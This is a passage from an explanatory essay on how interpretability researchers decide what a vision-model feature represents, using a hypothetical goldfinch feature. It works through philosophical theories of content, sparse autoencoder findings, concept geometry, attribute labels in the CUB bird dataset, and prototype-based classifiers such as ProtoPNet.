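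The philosophers Adams and Aizawa also objected that microelectrodes could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs could. Researchers can similarly set a feature's value directly in a network. That cause doesn't depend on birds, so if it counts, no feature in the network meets Fodor's condition.

### Theories based on use and selection

Teleological theories explain a state's content by what the state is for. In the example from *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), cats that can represent birds eat better and are more likely to have kittens, so representing birds has a biological function, as pumping blood does. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. A state can likewise fail at its function, so these theories allow for misrepresentation.

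Ruth Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. The frog's prey-catching system helped past frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the state it uses represents frog food. For a feature in a network, the consumers are the later layers. Suppose that high values of the goldfinch feature raised the model's scores for yellow species, and that this improved its answers only when the image showed such a bird. The feature would then represent "yellow bird", and its responses to lemons would be errors.

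Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan also involves a colour. He imagined the kimu, colour-blind animals in which a mutation produces a new brain state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill every morning to see the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf and that no kimu represents red, even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts this result. It would be odd for feature labelling, because a feature that responded to yellow wherever it occurred might not represent yellow.

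Karen Neander's theory implies that the kimu do represent red. She held that a visual system has the function of responding to certain causes, and that selection can only have favoured sensitivities the system had. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. A vision model can't detect ancestry or DNA in a photograph, so by the same argument the goldfinch feature could represent a combination of colour, shape and texture, but not membership of a biological species.

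On Neander's view, a healthy frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand has. The main difficulty is explaining how a representation can be about anything other than appearances. Thoughts about tomorrow, for example, are not caused by tomorrow, and Neander offered her theory only for perception. The theory therefore suits a feature in an early layer better than one near the output of a species classifier, where "goldfinch" is a plausible reading.

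For artificial systems, Landau and Keren recommend another account, by Nicholas Shea, which allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution. A state usually correlates with several things, and in Shea's account it represents the one whose correlation with it explains how the system succeeds at its task. If the task is to find birds, the goldfinch feature helps because 40 of the 45 images that activate it show a bird, and its responses to lemons are errors. If the task is to sort images by colour, the feature helps because all 45 show something yellow, and its responses to lemons are correct.

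Shea's account also softens an objection to theories that rely on history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning accidentally creating Swampman, an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman has no history of selection, so teleological theories imply that its brain states have no content, even though they work just like the original's. Shea accepts that these states have no content when Swampman first appears, but holds that they acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback. A network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance would be in a similar position.

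### The same feature in three models

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can play the part of natural selection for language models. Training keeps changes that reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error, and they take the function of a set of weights to be its role in reducing the loss. Mutations are random and training steps are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter, since both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that teleological theories might rely on correlations in the learning environment.

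If they are right, identical responses in two models can have different contents. Imagine three models that each contain a feature active on the same 45 images, and suppose that what activates it in every case is a rounded yellow surface. Millikan's approach might then give these results:

| Model | Training task | Content of the feature | Response to the lemons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species classifier | Name the species in photographs of birds | One of the yellow species | Error |
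| Self-supervised model | Predict hidden patches from visible ones, without labels | Rounded yellow surface | Correct |
| Image-text model | Match photographs with their captions | Yellow bird | Error |

The species classifier is trained only on images of birds, so detecting birds in general would not help it, but its feature helps it distinguish yellow species from others. The self-supervised model can use the feature to predict that a hidden patch next to a yellow one is also yellow, which works as well for a lemon as for a bird. Captions often mention birds and colours, and a lemon's caption would not mention a bird or feathers, so the image-text model does better if its feature tracks yellow birds. On Neander's approach, all three features would represent a rounded yellow surface, because that is what each model learned to respond to.

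Landau and Keren make a related point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models converge on similar representations because they all approximate the same reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs different models treat as similar. Two models might both place goldfinches near canaries and far from gulls, but this wouldn't show whether either model represents colour or species. Landau and Keren also cite later work in which much of the apparent convergence disappeared after a correction for chance similarities.

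Training history has a further advantage over evolution as a basis for content. Fodor doubted that natural selection could shape details as fine as the responses of particular neurons, but training adjusts a network's individual weights. The latents of a sparse autoencoder are a harder case because they are trained to reconstruct the model's activations, not to name birds. A latent could inherit a content such as "yellow bird" only if the direction it picks out already had the function of representing yellow birds in the model.

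Even a complete training history may not determine which level of abstraction a feature represents, because a feature that reduces the loss does so in several steps. Neander gave the example of an antelope gene that changes haemoglobin, so that the antelope takes up more oxygen, can move to higher ground and finds better pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. In the species classifier, the feature responds to a rounded yellow surface and raises the scores of yellow species, which makes the model's answer more accurate. All of these steps helped reduce the loss. Under Neander's rule the feature represents the surface, and under Millikan's it represents the species, but the training record doesn't show which rule to use.

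The task can also be described in more than one way. Baker and colleagues consider a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food, because the rat might be able to climb out over a rough wall. Similarly, a classifier's task could be to identify species or to reproduce the labels that people gave to its training images. If people had labelled some of the canaries as goldfinches, classifying those canaries as goldfinches would be wrong under the first description but right under the second.

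### Whether there has to be one answer

Some philosophers conclude that no single level is correct. Daniel Dennett sees nothing wrong with indeterminate content in a case like the frog's. David Papineau holds that content is indeterminate in creatures that don't have separate beliefs and desires, which would presumably include an image classifier. Frances Egan argues in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no available informational or teleological theory picks out contents as precise as those we usually attribute to minds. Artiga agrees in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that existing accounts fail, but proposes a new version of teleosemantics to solve the problem.

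Baker and colleagues defend a pluralist view. They distinguish three ways researchers use the word "representation": for states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. They argue that each use serves different purposes, and that what a state represents can also depend on who is using it. For example, a baby's distress may represent only its internal condition to the baby, but a need for help within the pair of baby and parent.

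On this view, the right label for the goldfinch feature depends on what we want to know. "Rounded yellow surface" best predicts which new images will activate it. "Yellow species" may better explain how the species classifier gets its answers right. Someone looking for bird photographs could reasonably treat the feature as a bird detector, since 89% of the images it selects show birds, provided they know that it misses 160 of the 200 bird images. "Goldfinch" would still be a poor label for most purposes, because 35 of the 45 active images show something else.

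Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, replies that this position is unstable and threatens to collapse into dualism, which treats content as something beyond the physical world; eliminativism, which denies that there is any content; or naturalism, which explains content by natural facts. To see why, we can ask what makes "yellow species" the right answer to a question about the classifier. If a fact about how the classifier works makes it right, then that fact seems to fix the content, as naturalism holds. If no fact makes it right, it's hard to see why the feature has any content.

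A pluralist can reply that there are many such facts, and that which of them matter depends on the question. This seems right for feature labels, because Millikan and Neander could agree about everything that happened in a frog or a network and still disagree about its content. But it makes a label incomplete without the question it answers. *How Frogs See the World* proposes narrowing the choice by testing theories of content against our best scientific explanations of behaviour rather than against intuition. If the species classifier calls a lemon a goldfinch, for example, "rounded yellow surface" explains why the feature responded to the lemon, and "yellow species" explains why the later layers turned that response into the name of a bird.

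Pluralism also allows for labels to be false. Baker and colleagues accept that, whatever we mean by "representation", we can still ask whether a system has the structure that an account attributes to it. Calling the feature "yellow species" implies that the later layers use it to tell species apart. If they don't use it, the label is wrong, however closely the feature's activations track the yellow birds.

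## What the network stores for a patch

The model's first vector for a patch on the goldfinch's breast encodes little more than colour, some texture and position. By the last layer, attention may have added the bird's species and the kind of scene.

Attention works through several parallel units called heads. For each patch, a head computes one weight $\alpha_j$ for every patch in the image. It uses the weights to average a set of vectors $v_j$, which it has computed from those patches:

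$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1 .$$

The model transforms the averages from all the heads and adds them to the patch's own vector. Suppose one head gives equal weight to all 196 patches. About half a percent of its average then comes from the breast patch, and a quarter comes from the 49 patches that show the goldfinch, including its black wings. Repeated mixing like this is consistent with late layers tending to represent objects and scenes rather than colours.

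One vector can therefore encode "yellow", "breast", "goldfinch" and "bird" together, and four separate features could each detect one of them. If one latent responds to yellow wherever it occurs and another responds to goldfinches, both can be active on the breast patch, and each still has a definite meaning. So if the heat map of a late-layer feature peaks on plain yellow, that is no reason to prefer "yellow" to "goldfinch" as the feature's meaning.

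### What a crop shows on its own

In *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) measured how much of a picture a classifier needs without any context. They used greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels from ten classes, including birds, cats, cars and trees. The object usually fills the frame. They trained 16 networks, each for a different patch size, from 32 pixels across down to 2. Each network had to find the most informative patch in an image and classify the image from that patch alone.

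With patches of 12 by 12 pixels, or 14% of the image, the networks reached 50% accuracy. Some classes needed only a small distinctive part such as a wheel, or a texture such as foliage, but birds and cats needed coarser structure. Confidence often fell suddenly as patches shrank. For 3,492 of the 5,000 test images, at least one two-pixel reduction in patch width lowered confidence in the correct class by more than 0.5. In an earlier run that included both cars and trucks, the network could not tell the two classes apart in small patches showing wheels, so it tended to favour one at the expense of the other.

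One of the goldfinch's 49 patches covers about 2% of the bird. In Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's images, that would be a square less than five pixels wide. The comparison is rough, since a 16-by-16 patch has more detail than that, and colour helps recognition. But telling a goldfinch from a canary is harder than telling a bird from a car. If a feature reliably separates the breast patches of goldfinches from those of canaries, most of the information it uses probably comes from elsewhere in the image.

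### How far a feature depends on its surroundings

The Kempner Institute team found latents in DINOv2 that are active away from the object they depend on. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active almost everywhere except on the animal, but stopped responding when the researchers masked the animal. They call such latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning roughly "the object is present, but not here". A similar latent for goldfinches would be active on the thistle and inactive on the bird, so its heat map would look like that of a thistle latent even though its response depended on the goldfinch.

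In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) propose a way to measure how much each latent in a dictionary depends on context. They point out that a latent labelled "dog" might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. To compute their *Contextual Dependency Score* (CDS), they take the five images that activate a latent most, enlarge each one slightly, and cut two crops from it, one shifted by a single patch relative to the other. On a 14-by-14 grid, the crops share 13 by 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the positions of these patches and a strip of their surroundings differ.

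The latent produces one activation map for each crop. After scaling both maps to sum to 1, the researchers compute the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least total distance that activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. The score is

$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{k\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{k} \text{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)}, M_2^{(m)}\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of images and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid, here $13\sqrt{2} \approx 18.4$. If the activation stays on the same part of the bird, the score is 0. If all of it jumps three patches to the side, the score is $3/18.4 \approx 0.16$, which is above the threshold of 0.14 that Ro and colleagues chose for the smallest of their three CLIP models.

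In that model, 17,329 latents fell below the threshold and 7,247 above it. The high-scoring latents respond mostly to *outlier tokens*, a few patch vectors with unusually large values that tend to occur in plain background areas. Earlier work found that these vectors contain less detail about their own patch and more information about the whole image. A patch of empty sky could therefore hold more information about the scene than a patch on the goldfinch.

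To test what the two groups do, Ro and colleagues subtracted each group's contribution from the patch vectors and trained simple linear models on the remainder. In the smallest CLIP model, removing the low-scoring latents reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74.8% to 64.9%, while removing the high-scoring ones raised it to 75.5%. On segmentation, where the model must assign a category to each pixel, removing the low-scoring latents reduced the score from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the high-scoring ones left it almost unchanged at 26.0. Segmentation results were similar for DINOv2 and two other families of models. In one CLIP model with higher image resolution, however, removing either group improved ImageNet accuracy.

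The high-scoring latents are nearly inactive on ordinary patches, and removing them changes little there, which makes the segmentation result less surprising. The CDS is good at finding latents whose location is unstable, but a low score doesn't show whether the goldfinch feature responds to the species or only to yellow. Shifting the crop by one patch leaves nearly the whole bird in view, and scaling the maps hides any change in the overall strength of the response. A latent that responds to the species based on the head and wings, but always peaks on the breast, would therefore get a low score, as would one that detects only yellow.

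### A child concept as its parent plus an offset

The most precise proposal for how one vector could carry both "bird" and "goldfinch" comes from research on language models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from how such a model chooses its next word. The model has a vector for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for each word $y$, and a word is more probable if the inner product of the two is larger. They look for a vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ that, when added to the text's vector, makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal word and another.

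Such a vector must raise the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by the same amount, so it must have the same product with every animal word. Park and colleagues set its length so that this product equals the length squared. For every animal word $y$,

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot g(y) = \lVert \ell_{\text{animal}} \rVert^2, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \big(g(y) - \ell_{\text{animal}}\big) = 0 .$$

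Whatever distinguishes a particular animal from animals in general is therefore at right angles to the "animal" vector. The same relation holds between a concept and any more specific one:

$$\ell_{\text{goldfinch}} = \ell_{\text{bird}} + \text{offset}, \qquad \ell_{\text{bird}} \cdot \text{offset} = 0 .$$

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) describes "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and "corgi, given that it is a dog".

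Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. In Gemma, the similarities between the vectors reproduced the WordNet hierarchy, and the offsets at successive levels were nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts. The perpendicular offsets are weaker evidence than the similarities, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same structure appears "practically everywhere", including places where it should not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the geometry to patterns in which words appear together. If so, the geometry reflects how people write and may not appear in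 a model trained on images alone.

Work beyond language models has begun to use the same geometry. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds the right-angle condition into a method for classifying images, and *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) constructs a hierarchy of this form mathematically. Neither shows that an ordinary vision model arranges its concepts this way. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports measurements of average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It was about 0.72 between a child and its parent, about 0 between the offset and the parent, and about −0.30 between the offsets of two siblings.

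These averages allow a rough calculation for the goldfinch. Suppose the vector for each bird species has length 1. The part it shares with "bird" then has length 0.72, and the offset has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.72^2} \approx 0.69$. Three possible features would then take these values:

| Direction of the feature | Value on "goldfinch" | Value on another species |
|---|---|---|
| The "bird" vector | 0.52 | 0.52 |
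| The offset from "bird" to "goldfinch" | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| The whole "goldfinch" vector | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The first feature represents "bird", the second represents "goldfinch", and the third combines the two. The third responds most strongly to goldfinches and about a third as strongly to any other bird. It will detect only goldfinches if its threshold is 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.2 it will respond to all birds and still rank goldfinches first. Its response to other birds, 0.37 in the table, depends on the number of sibling species. In the construction for CLIP, the cosine between the offsets of $b$ siblings is $-1/(b-1)$, so −0.30 corresponds to about four siblings. With 200 species the cosine would be close to 0, and the response would rise to 0.52.

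The hierarchy has no fixed place for "yellow", which is neither a parent nor a child of "bird". The model could add a separate vector for any yellow object. But yellow also distinguishes goldfinches from most other birds, so the offset from "bird" to "goldfinch" may include some of it. In that case, a feature for the offset would respond weakly to a lemon, even without the vector for "bird".

### A mixture of archetypes

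The Kempner Institute team proposes a different arrangement for DINOv2, in which a patch's vector is a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture combines a few landmark vectors, called *archetypes*, from one group. In their example, a patch might be a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. If $a_{ij}$ is the $j$-th archetype in group $i$, then

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1,$$

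where $S$ is the small set of groups in use. The researchers call this the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*, after the mathematical name for adding every point of one shape to every point of another. A goldfinch patch might be mostly finch with a little sparrow in the animal group, and mostly yellow with a little orange in the colour group.

Their theoretical argument is based on how attention works. Each head's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so its output is a mixture of the vectors it averages, and adding the outputs of several heads gives a sum of mixtures. This establishes the mathematical form, but the archetypes in the proof are vectors computed from the patches of the current image. The proof doesn't require one head to mix animals and another to mix colours, or the same archetypes to recur across images.

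In experiments on DINOv2's last layer, a straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the region where real patch vectors lie, while a path made of short steps between neighbouring vectors can stay inside it. Ten archetypes per image were enough to reconstruct the patch vectors at least as accurately as the team's SAE, which has 32,000 latents. This comparison favours the archetypes, because they can be fitted to a single image while the SAE's dictionary has to work for all images. The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together. The researchers call these results preliminary evidence, since other geometries could produce the same patterns.

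For the goldfinch, the two proposals differ most over "bird". In Park and colleagues' geometry, every bird patch contains the same "bird" vector, so a single direction can detect it. With archetypes, "bird" could instead be a region between the finch, gull and owl archetypes, with no vector shared by all three. They also differ over "yellow". A direction has no upper limit, so a patch can always be yellower, but a mixture is as yellow as it can be when all the weight in its colour group is on the yellow archetype. The proposals partly overlap, because Park and colleagues also represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a shape with one corner for each.

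Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer don't determine the groups. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. A researcher could therefore describe the same hexagon of vectors as two properties with three archetypes each (such as three animals and three colours) or as three properties with two archetypes each. The Kempner Institute team suggests that attention weights and earlier layers could help identify the right decomposition.

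### Testing the linear picture

SAEs rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set. Under this hypothesis, the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, and each matches a concept people can understand. The Kempner Institute team found that DINOv2 fits this only partly. Some of their latents formed tight clusters, and some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Such a pair is better understood as the two ends of one scale than as two independent concepts.

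*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) tests whether dictionaries with the right mathematical properties are also easier to understand. It compares 27 combinations of three kinds of SAE, three vision models and three image collections. To score a latent, the researchers divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have one model caption every square. A language model reads the captions alongside the latent's activations and proposes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the activations on squares from other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

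No combination averaged above 0.43, and the score did not correlate strongly with how sparse a dictionary was or how close its directions were to right angles. Sparser dictionaries had more overlap between their directions rather than less, but this result needs caution because the 27 combinations fall into three clusters, one for each kind of SAE. For one kind, the measured overlap is identical to four decimal places on all three image collections, so it can hardly depend on what those dictionaries learned from the images.

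The scoring method also favours some levels of description. The captioning model sees one square at a time and is told to describe "the texture, shapes, and colors" in it. A square from the goldfinch's breast would get a caption about yellow feathers. A latent that encoded the species using information from the surrounding patches would then score badly even if its meaning were clear, because no caption of that square could mention the species. The researchers say that a low score may come from the captions or the language model. Their results give good reason not to treat sparsity or right angles as evidence of interpretability, but they don't show that vision models lack linear concepts.

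### Labels that follow the species

Another way to find out what a vector stores is to train a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a labelled property from the vector. If the probe succeeds, the vector contains something that predicts the label, but this may not be the property the label names. The two can easily differ in the standard collection of bird photographs.

Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Researchers often use it to train *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of concepts from an image and then predict the class from those concepts alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that misidentifies a bird because it misses the concept "striped chest". A user who sees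 the stripes in the picture can switch the concept on, and the model then corrects its answer.

The original labels are noisy because a single non-expert crowd worker judged each photograph, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it reddish-brown. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) deals with this by majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The researchers then keep only attributes that belong to at least ten species, which leaves 112. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) follows the same procedure and says that it improves overall performance but may harm fairness in some cases.

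After the vote, a bird's species determines its attribute labels. A "yellow breast" probe can therefore get every label right by recognising a list of species, without using the colour of the breast. Suppose we add ten more goldfinches to the probing set, some in drab winter plumage and some facing away from the camera, and assume that all the yellow birds belong to species for which the vote gives "yellow breast". The set now has 50 birds with that label, but only 40 with a yellow breast in view. A probe that recognises the species finds all 50, but a probe that detects visible yellow breasts finds only 40, and the evaluation counts the other ten as mistakes.

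The labels can also make different concepts indistinguishable. Bogani and colleagues' bird study used only two species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. With species-level labels, any concept that separates the two is labelled present in every photograph of one and absent in every photograph of the other, so "striped chest" has the same labels as any other concept that marks the same species. A user who looks at the chest to correct a "striped chest" prediction may be correcting a detector that does not depend on the chest.

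*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) distinguishes these *by-class* labels from the original *by-instance* ones, which record what a worker saw in each photograph and how certain they were. The original labels are noisier, but they preserve differences between photographs of the same species, which can help distinguish "yellow breast" from "goldfinch". They also record when a part is not visible. If a "yellow breast" probe responds just as strongly to goldfinches whose breasts are hidden, it probably relies on the species or another part of the bird.

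A detector can also respond to the right photographs but in the wrong place. The patch-by-patch scores in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* partly test this, because an explanation scores high only if it predicts which squares of an image activate the latent. On CUB photographs, the average scores for the nine combinations of SAE and vision model ranged from 0.02 to 0.35. The scores are for SAE latents rather than probes trained on the attribute labels, and the captions could not mention context. But with correlations this low, a label such as "yellow breast" would often be a poor guide to where on the bird a latent responds.

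## Prototype patches: is the match in colour, shape, part or group?

Researchers add a label such as "yellow breast" to a feature after training. Some image classifiers instead store small pieces of training photographs, called *prototypes*, that illustrate their features. They classify a new image by how closely its patches resemble the prototypes. Each prototype is a feature whose value is a similarity score. To explain why such a model classified a bird as a goldfinch, we can put the stored picture of a goldfinch's breast beside the matching part of the new photograph.

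### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced this design as ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. A convolutional network, an older kind of vision model than the transformer, first turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. These 49 vectors play the same role as a transformer's patch vectors. A prototype is another vector of the same length. The model trained on the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

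The similarity between a patch vector $z$ and a prototype $p$ is

$$\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score rises as the distance between the vectors shrinks. A prototype's value for the whole image is its highest similarity to any of the 49 patches. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954 and a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. Ignoring $\epsilon$, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

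The model then multiplies each prototype's value by a weight and adds up the results for each species. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the evidence for that species included a head that scored 6.499 and a wing that scored 4.392.

Training has three stages:

1. The network and the prototypes change together. The loss rewards each training image for having a patch close to a prototype of its own species, and penalises patches close to prototypes of other species.
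2. Each prototype moves to the nearest patch vector from a training image of its species, so that it corresponds to a piece of a real photograph.
3. The weights change while everything else stays fixed. Most weights between a prototype and other species shrink towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning of the form "this is not a crow, so it may be a goldfinch".

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six underlying networks on cropped bird photographs. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, never more than 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes.

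The first stage gives some reason to interpret a prototype as representing a species. The loss goes up if a goldfinch prototype also matches canaries, whereas a sparse autoencoder's loss has no comparable penalty. But the penalty doesn't determine what the prototype responds to. The training patches nearest to one prototype all showed yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers, a description that combines a colour, a pattern, a part and a species.

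### One score for every kind of resemblance

"This looks like that" leaves out how the two patches look alike. ProtoPNet computes similarity from a single distance, which adds up the differences over all the numbers in the two vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that some of these numbers encode colour and the rest shape. A sparrow's breast that matched a goldfinch prototype exactly in shape but differed from it by 0.3 in colour would score $\log(1.3/0.3) \approx 1.47$, and so would a lemon that matched it exactly in colour but differed by 0.3 in shape.

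Even a perfect match can mislead a viewer about which features the model used. If the network discards hue in its early layers, a yellow breast and an otherwise identical blue one will have the same vector, but someone who sees two yellow breasts side by side will naturally think the colour matters.

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, call this problem *prototype ambiguity*. One of their examples is a prototype from the spotted catbird, which looks green to a person. The model scored it as very similar to a patch of a different colour on another species. The two patches shared a dotted pattern.

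### Editing colour, shape and texture

To find out which properties a prototype depends on, Nauta and colleagues make five copies of each image, each with one edit. They reduce the contrast, reduce the saturation, shift the hue, warp the shapes with a wave, or smooth away the texture with a noise filter. They tune the edits so that each moves the network's vectors by the same average distance. Otherwise, a property could seem important only because its edit was stronger.

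If $g$ is a prototype's similarity to the original image and $\hat g$ its similarity to the altered copy at the same location, the importance of the property for that image is $g - \hat g$. For a prototype's overall importance score, they average over all training images $k$ and give more weight to images that match the prototype well:

$$\frac{\sum_k (g_k-\hat g_k)\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}.$$

The weighting matters because most images don't contain the part in question. Suppose that shifting the hue lowers a prototype's similarity from 4 to 2 on the 40 yellow birds in the probing set, and that the other 960 images have a similarity of 0.1 before and after the shift. The importance of hue would be 0.08 with a plain average and 1.25 with the weighted average.

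Nauta and colleagues applied this to a ProtoPNet that had 2,000 prototypes and identified 78.3% of CUB's test images correctly. The importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes, while contrast and saturation usually had a moderate effect. One prototype showed webbed feet, but its score depended far more on hue than on shape, and the best matches from other species had red feet. Another showed a red eye but depended little on hue, and its best matches included black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked nearly the same to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

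The feet and the eye are convincing examples because the matches from other species agree with the scores. The statistical evidence is weaker. Nauta and colleagues report no significant difference in scores between training and test images, but their p-values are extremely small, which would normally indicate a significant difference. They ran no user study because, they argue, users cannot say what matters to a model.

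For a goldfinch prototype, a large drop after changing the hue would count against "breast" and "bird", which apply whatever the colour. "Yellow", "yellow bird" and "goldfinch" would remain possible, since each could depend on colour. The score also doesn't show which hues the prototype accepts, and smoothing the texture can slightly change the shape.

### Several patches for one prototype

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, reason that a person could work out the shared property more easily from several patches than from one. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the space of patch vectors, with a centre $c$ and a size $r$. The similarity becomes

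$$\min\left(\log\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-c\rVert^2+\epsilon},\; \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon}\right).$$

The second term is the maximum, and every patch inside the ball reaches it, so all of them match the prototype equally well. Any training patch in the ball can then illustrate the prototype, and the step that moves the prototype onto a single patch is unnecessary. One added loss term brings several prototypes of the correct species close to each training image, which helps to fill the balls with training patches, and another keeps the balls small.

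The size of a ball affects how general its prototype is. A small ball around a goldfinch's breast might contain only goldfinches, while a larger one might also include canaries. Ma and colleagues tried three starting sizes in one version with about 200 prototypes. With the smallest, only 61 balls contained any training patches, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5% when they removed the empty ones. The middle size left 188 usable prototypes and an accuracy of 85.2%. They warn that very large balls would group patches with unrelated meanings together.

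The change has little effect on accuracy. On CUB, with the same underlying networks, ProtoConcepts scored 77.9% against ProtoPNet's 78.0% in one comparison, and 80.7% against 80.1% in another. On Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, it scored 89.4%, against 89.3% for an earlier method that shares prototypes between classes.

For the user study, Ma and colleagues picked ten test images and took the model's two most probable classes for each. Crowd workers saw the prototypes for both classes, without the probabilities, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time, close to chance, with ProtoPNet. The difference is statistically significant, but the task measures whether people can predict a classification. Someone could predict it correctly and still be wrong about whether a prototype represents a colour or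 a part.

The extra patches sometimes correct the obvious interpretation of a single patch. ProtoPNet's explanation for classifying a male ruby-throated hummingbird used a prototype that showed a red throat. The patches in the corresponding ProtoConcepts ball suggested a broader concept that included the grey head and the change of colour towards the white breast.

How much several patches help depends on how they differ. Ten goldfinch breasts in one ball would leave the level of abstraction as unclear as ten top-activating images do. Including a canary would help, and because all the patches in a ball match equally well, the canary would not be ranked below the goldfinches and hidden from the viewer. Such mixtures are more likely when species share prototypes. In one version with shared prototypes, a single ball contained the slender beaks and black heads of orchard orioles and eastern towhees.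 The viewer still has to work out what the patches have in common, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

### A separate branch for colour

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from other properties within the model. One branch receives a greyscale copy of the image. The other receives a copy shrunk to a 28-by-28 grid of colours and processes each cell separately, so it can't detect a shape or texture that spans several cells.

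Both branches produce a map of scores between 0 and 1 for each part of each species, such as a goldfinch's breast. The model multiplies the two maps cell by cell and takes the highest product as the score for the part. A species' score is the average over its $K$ parts:

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{\text{cells}} \big( z^{\text{grey}}_k \cdot z^{\text{colour}}_k \big).$$

Because the multiplication comes first, the right shape and the right colour must occur in the same place. Some invented scores for the part "goldfinch breast" show the effect:

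| Patch | Grey branch | Colour branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch's breast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Canary's breast | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Sparrow's breast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Lemon | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The sparrow and the lemon get the same final score, as they did in ProtoPNet, but now the two factors show why each failed. The colour branch can also be used to test directly how wide a range of colours a prototype accepts. Pach and colleagues feed it 125 evenly spaced colours and count how many score below 0.5. A prototype that accepts only saturated yellow would reject more of them than one that accepts every warm colour.

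To keep the parts consistent across species, LucidPPN uses outlines of object parts from a separate model, PDiscoNet, which learns them from class labels alone. Another loss term trains the grey branch to classify as well as it can without colour.

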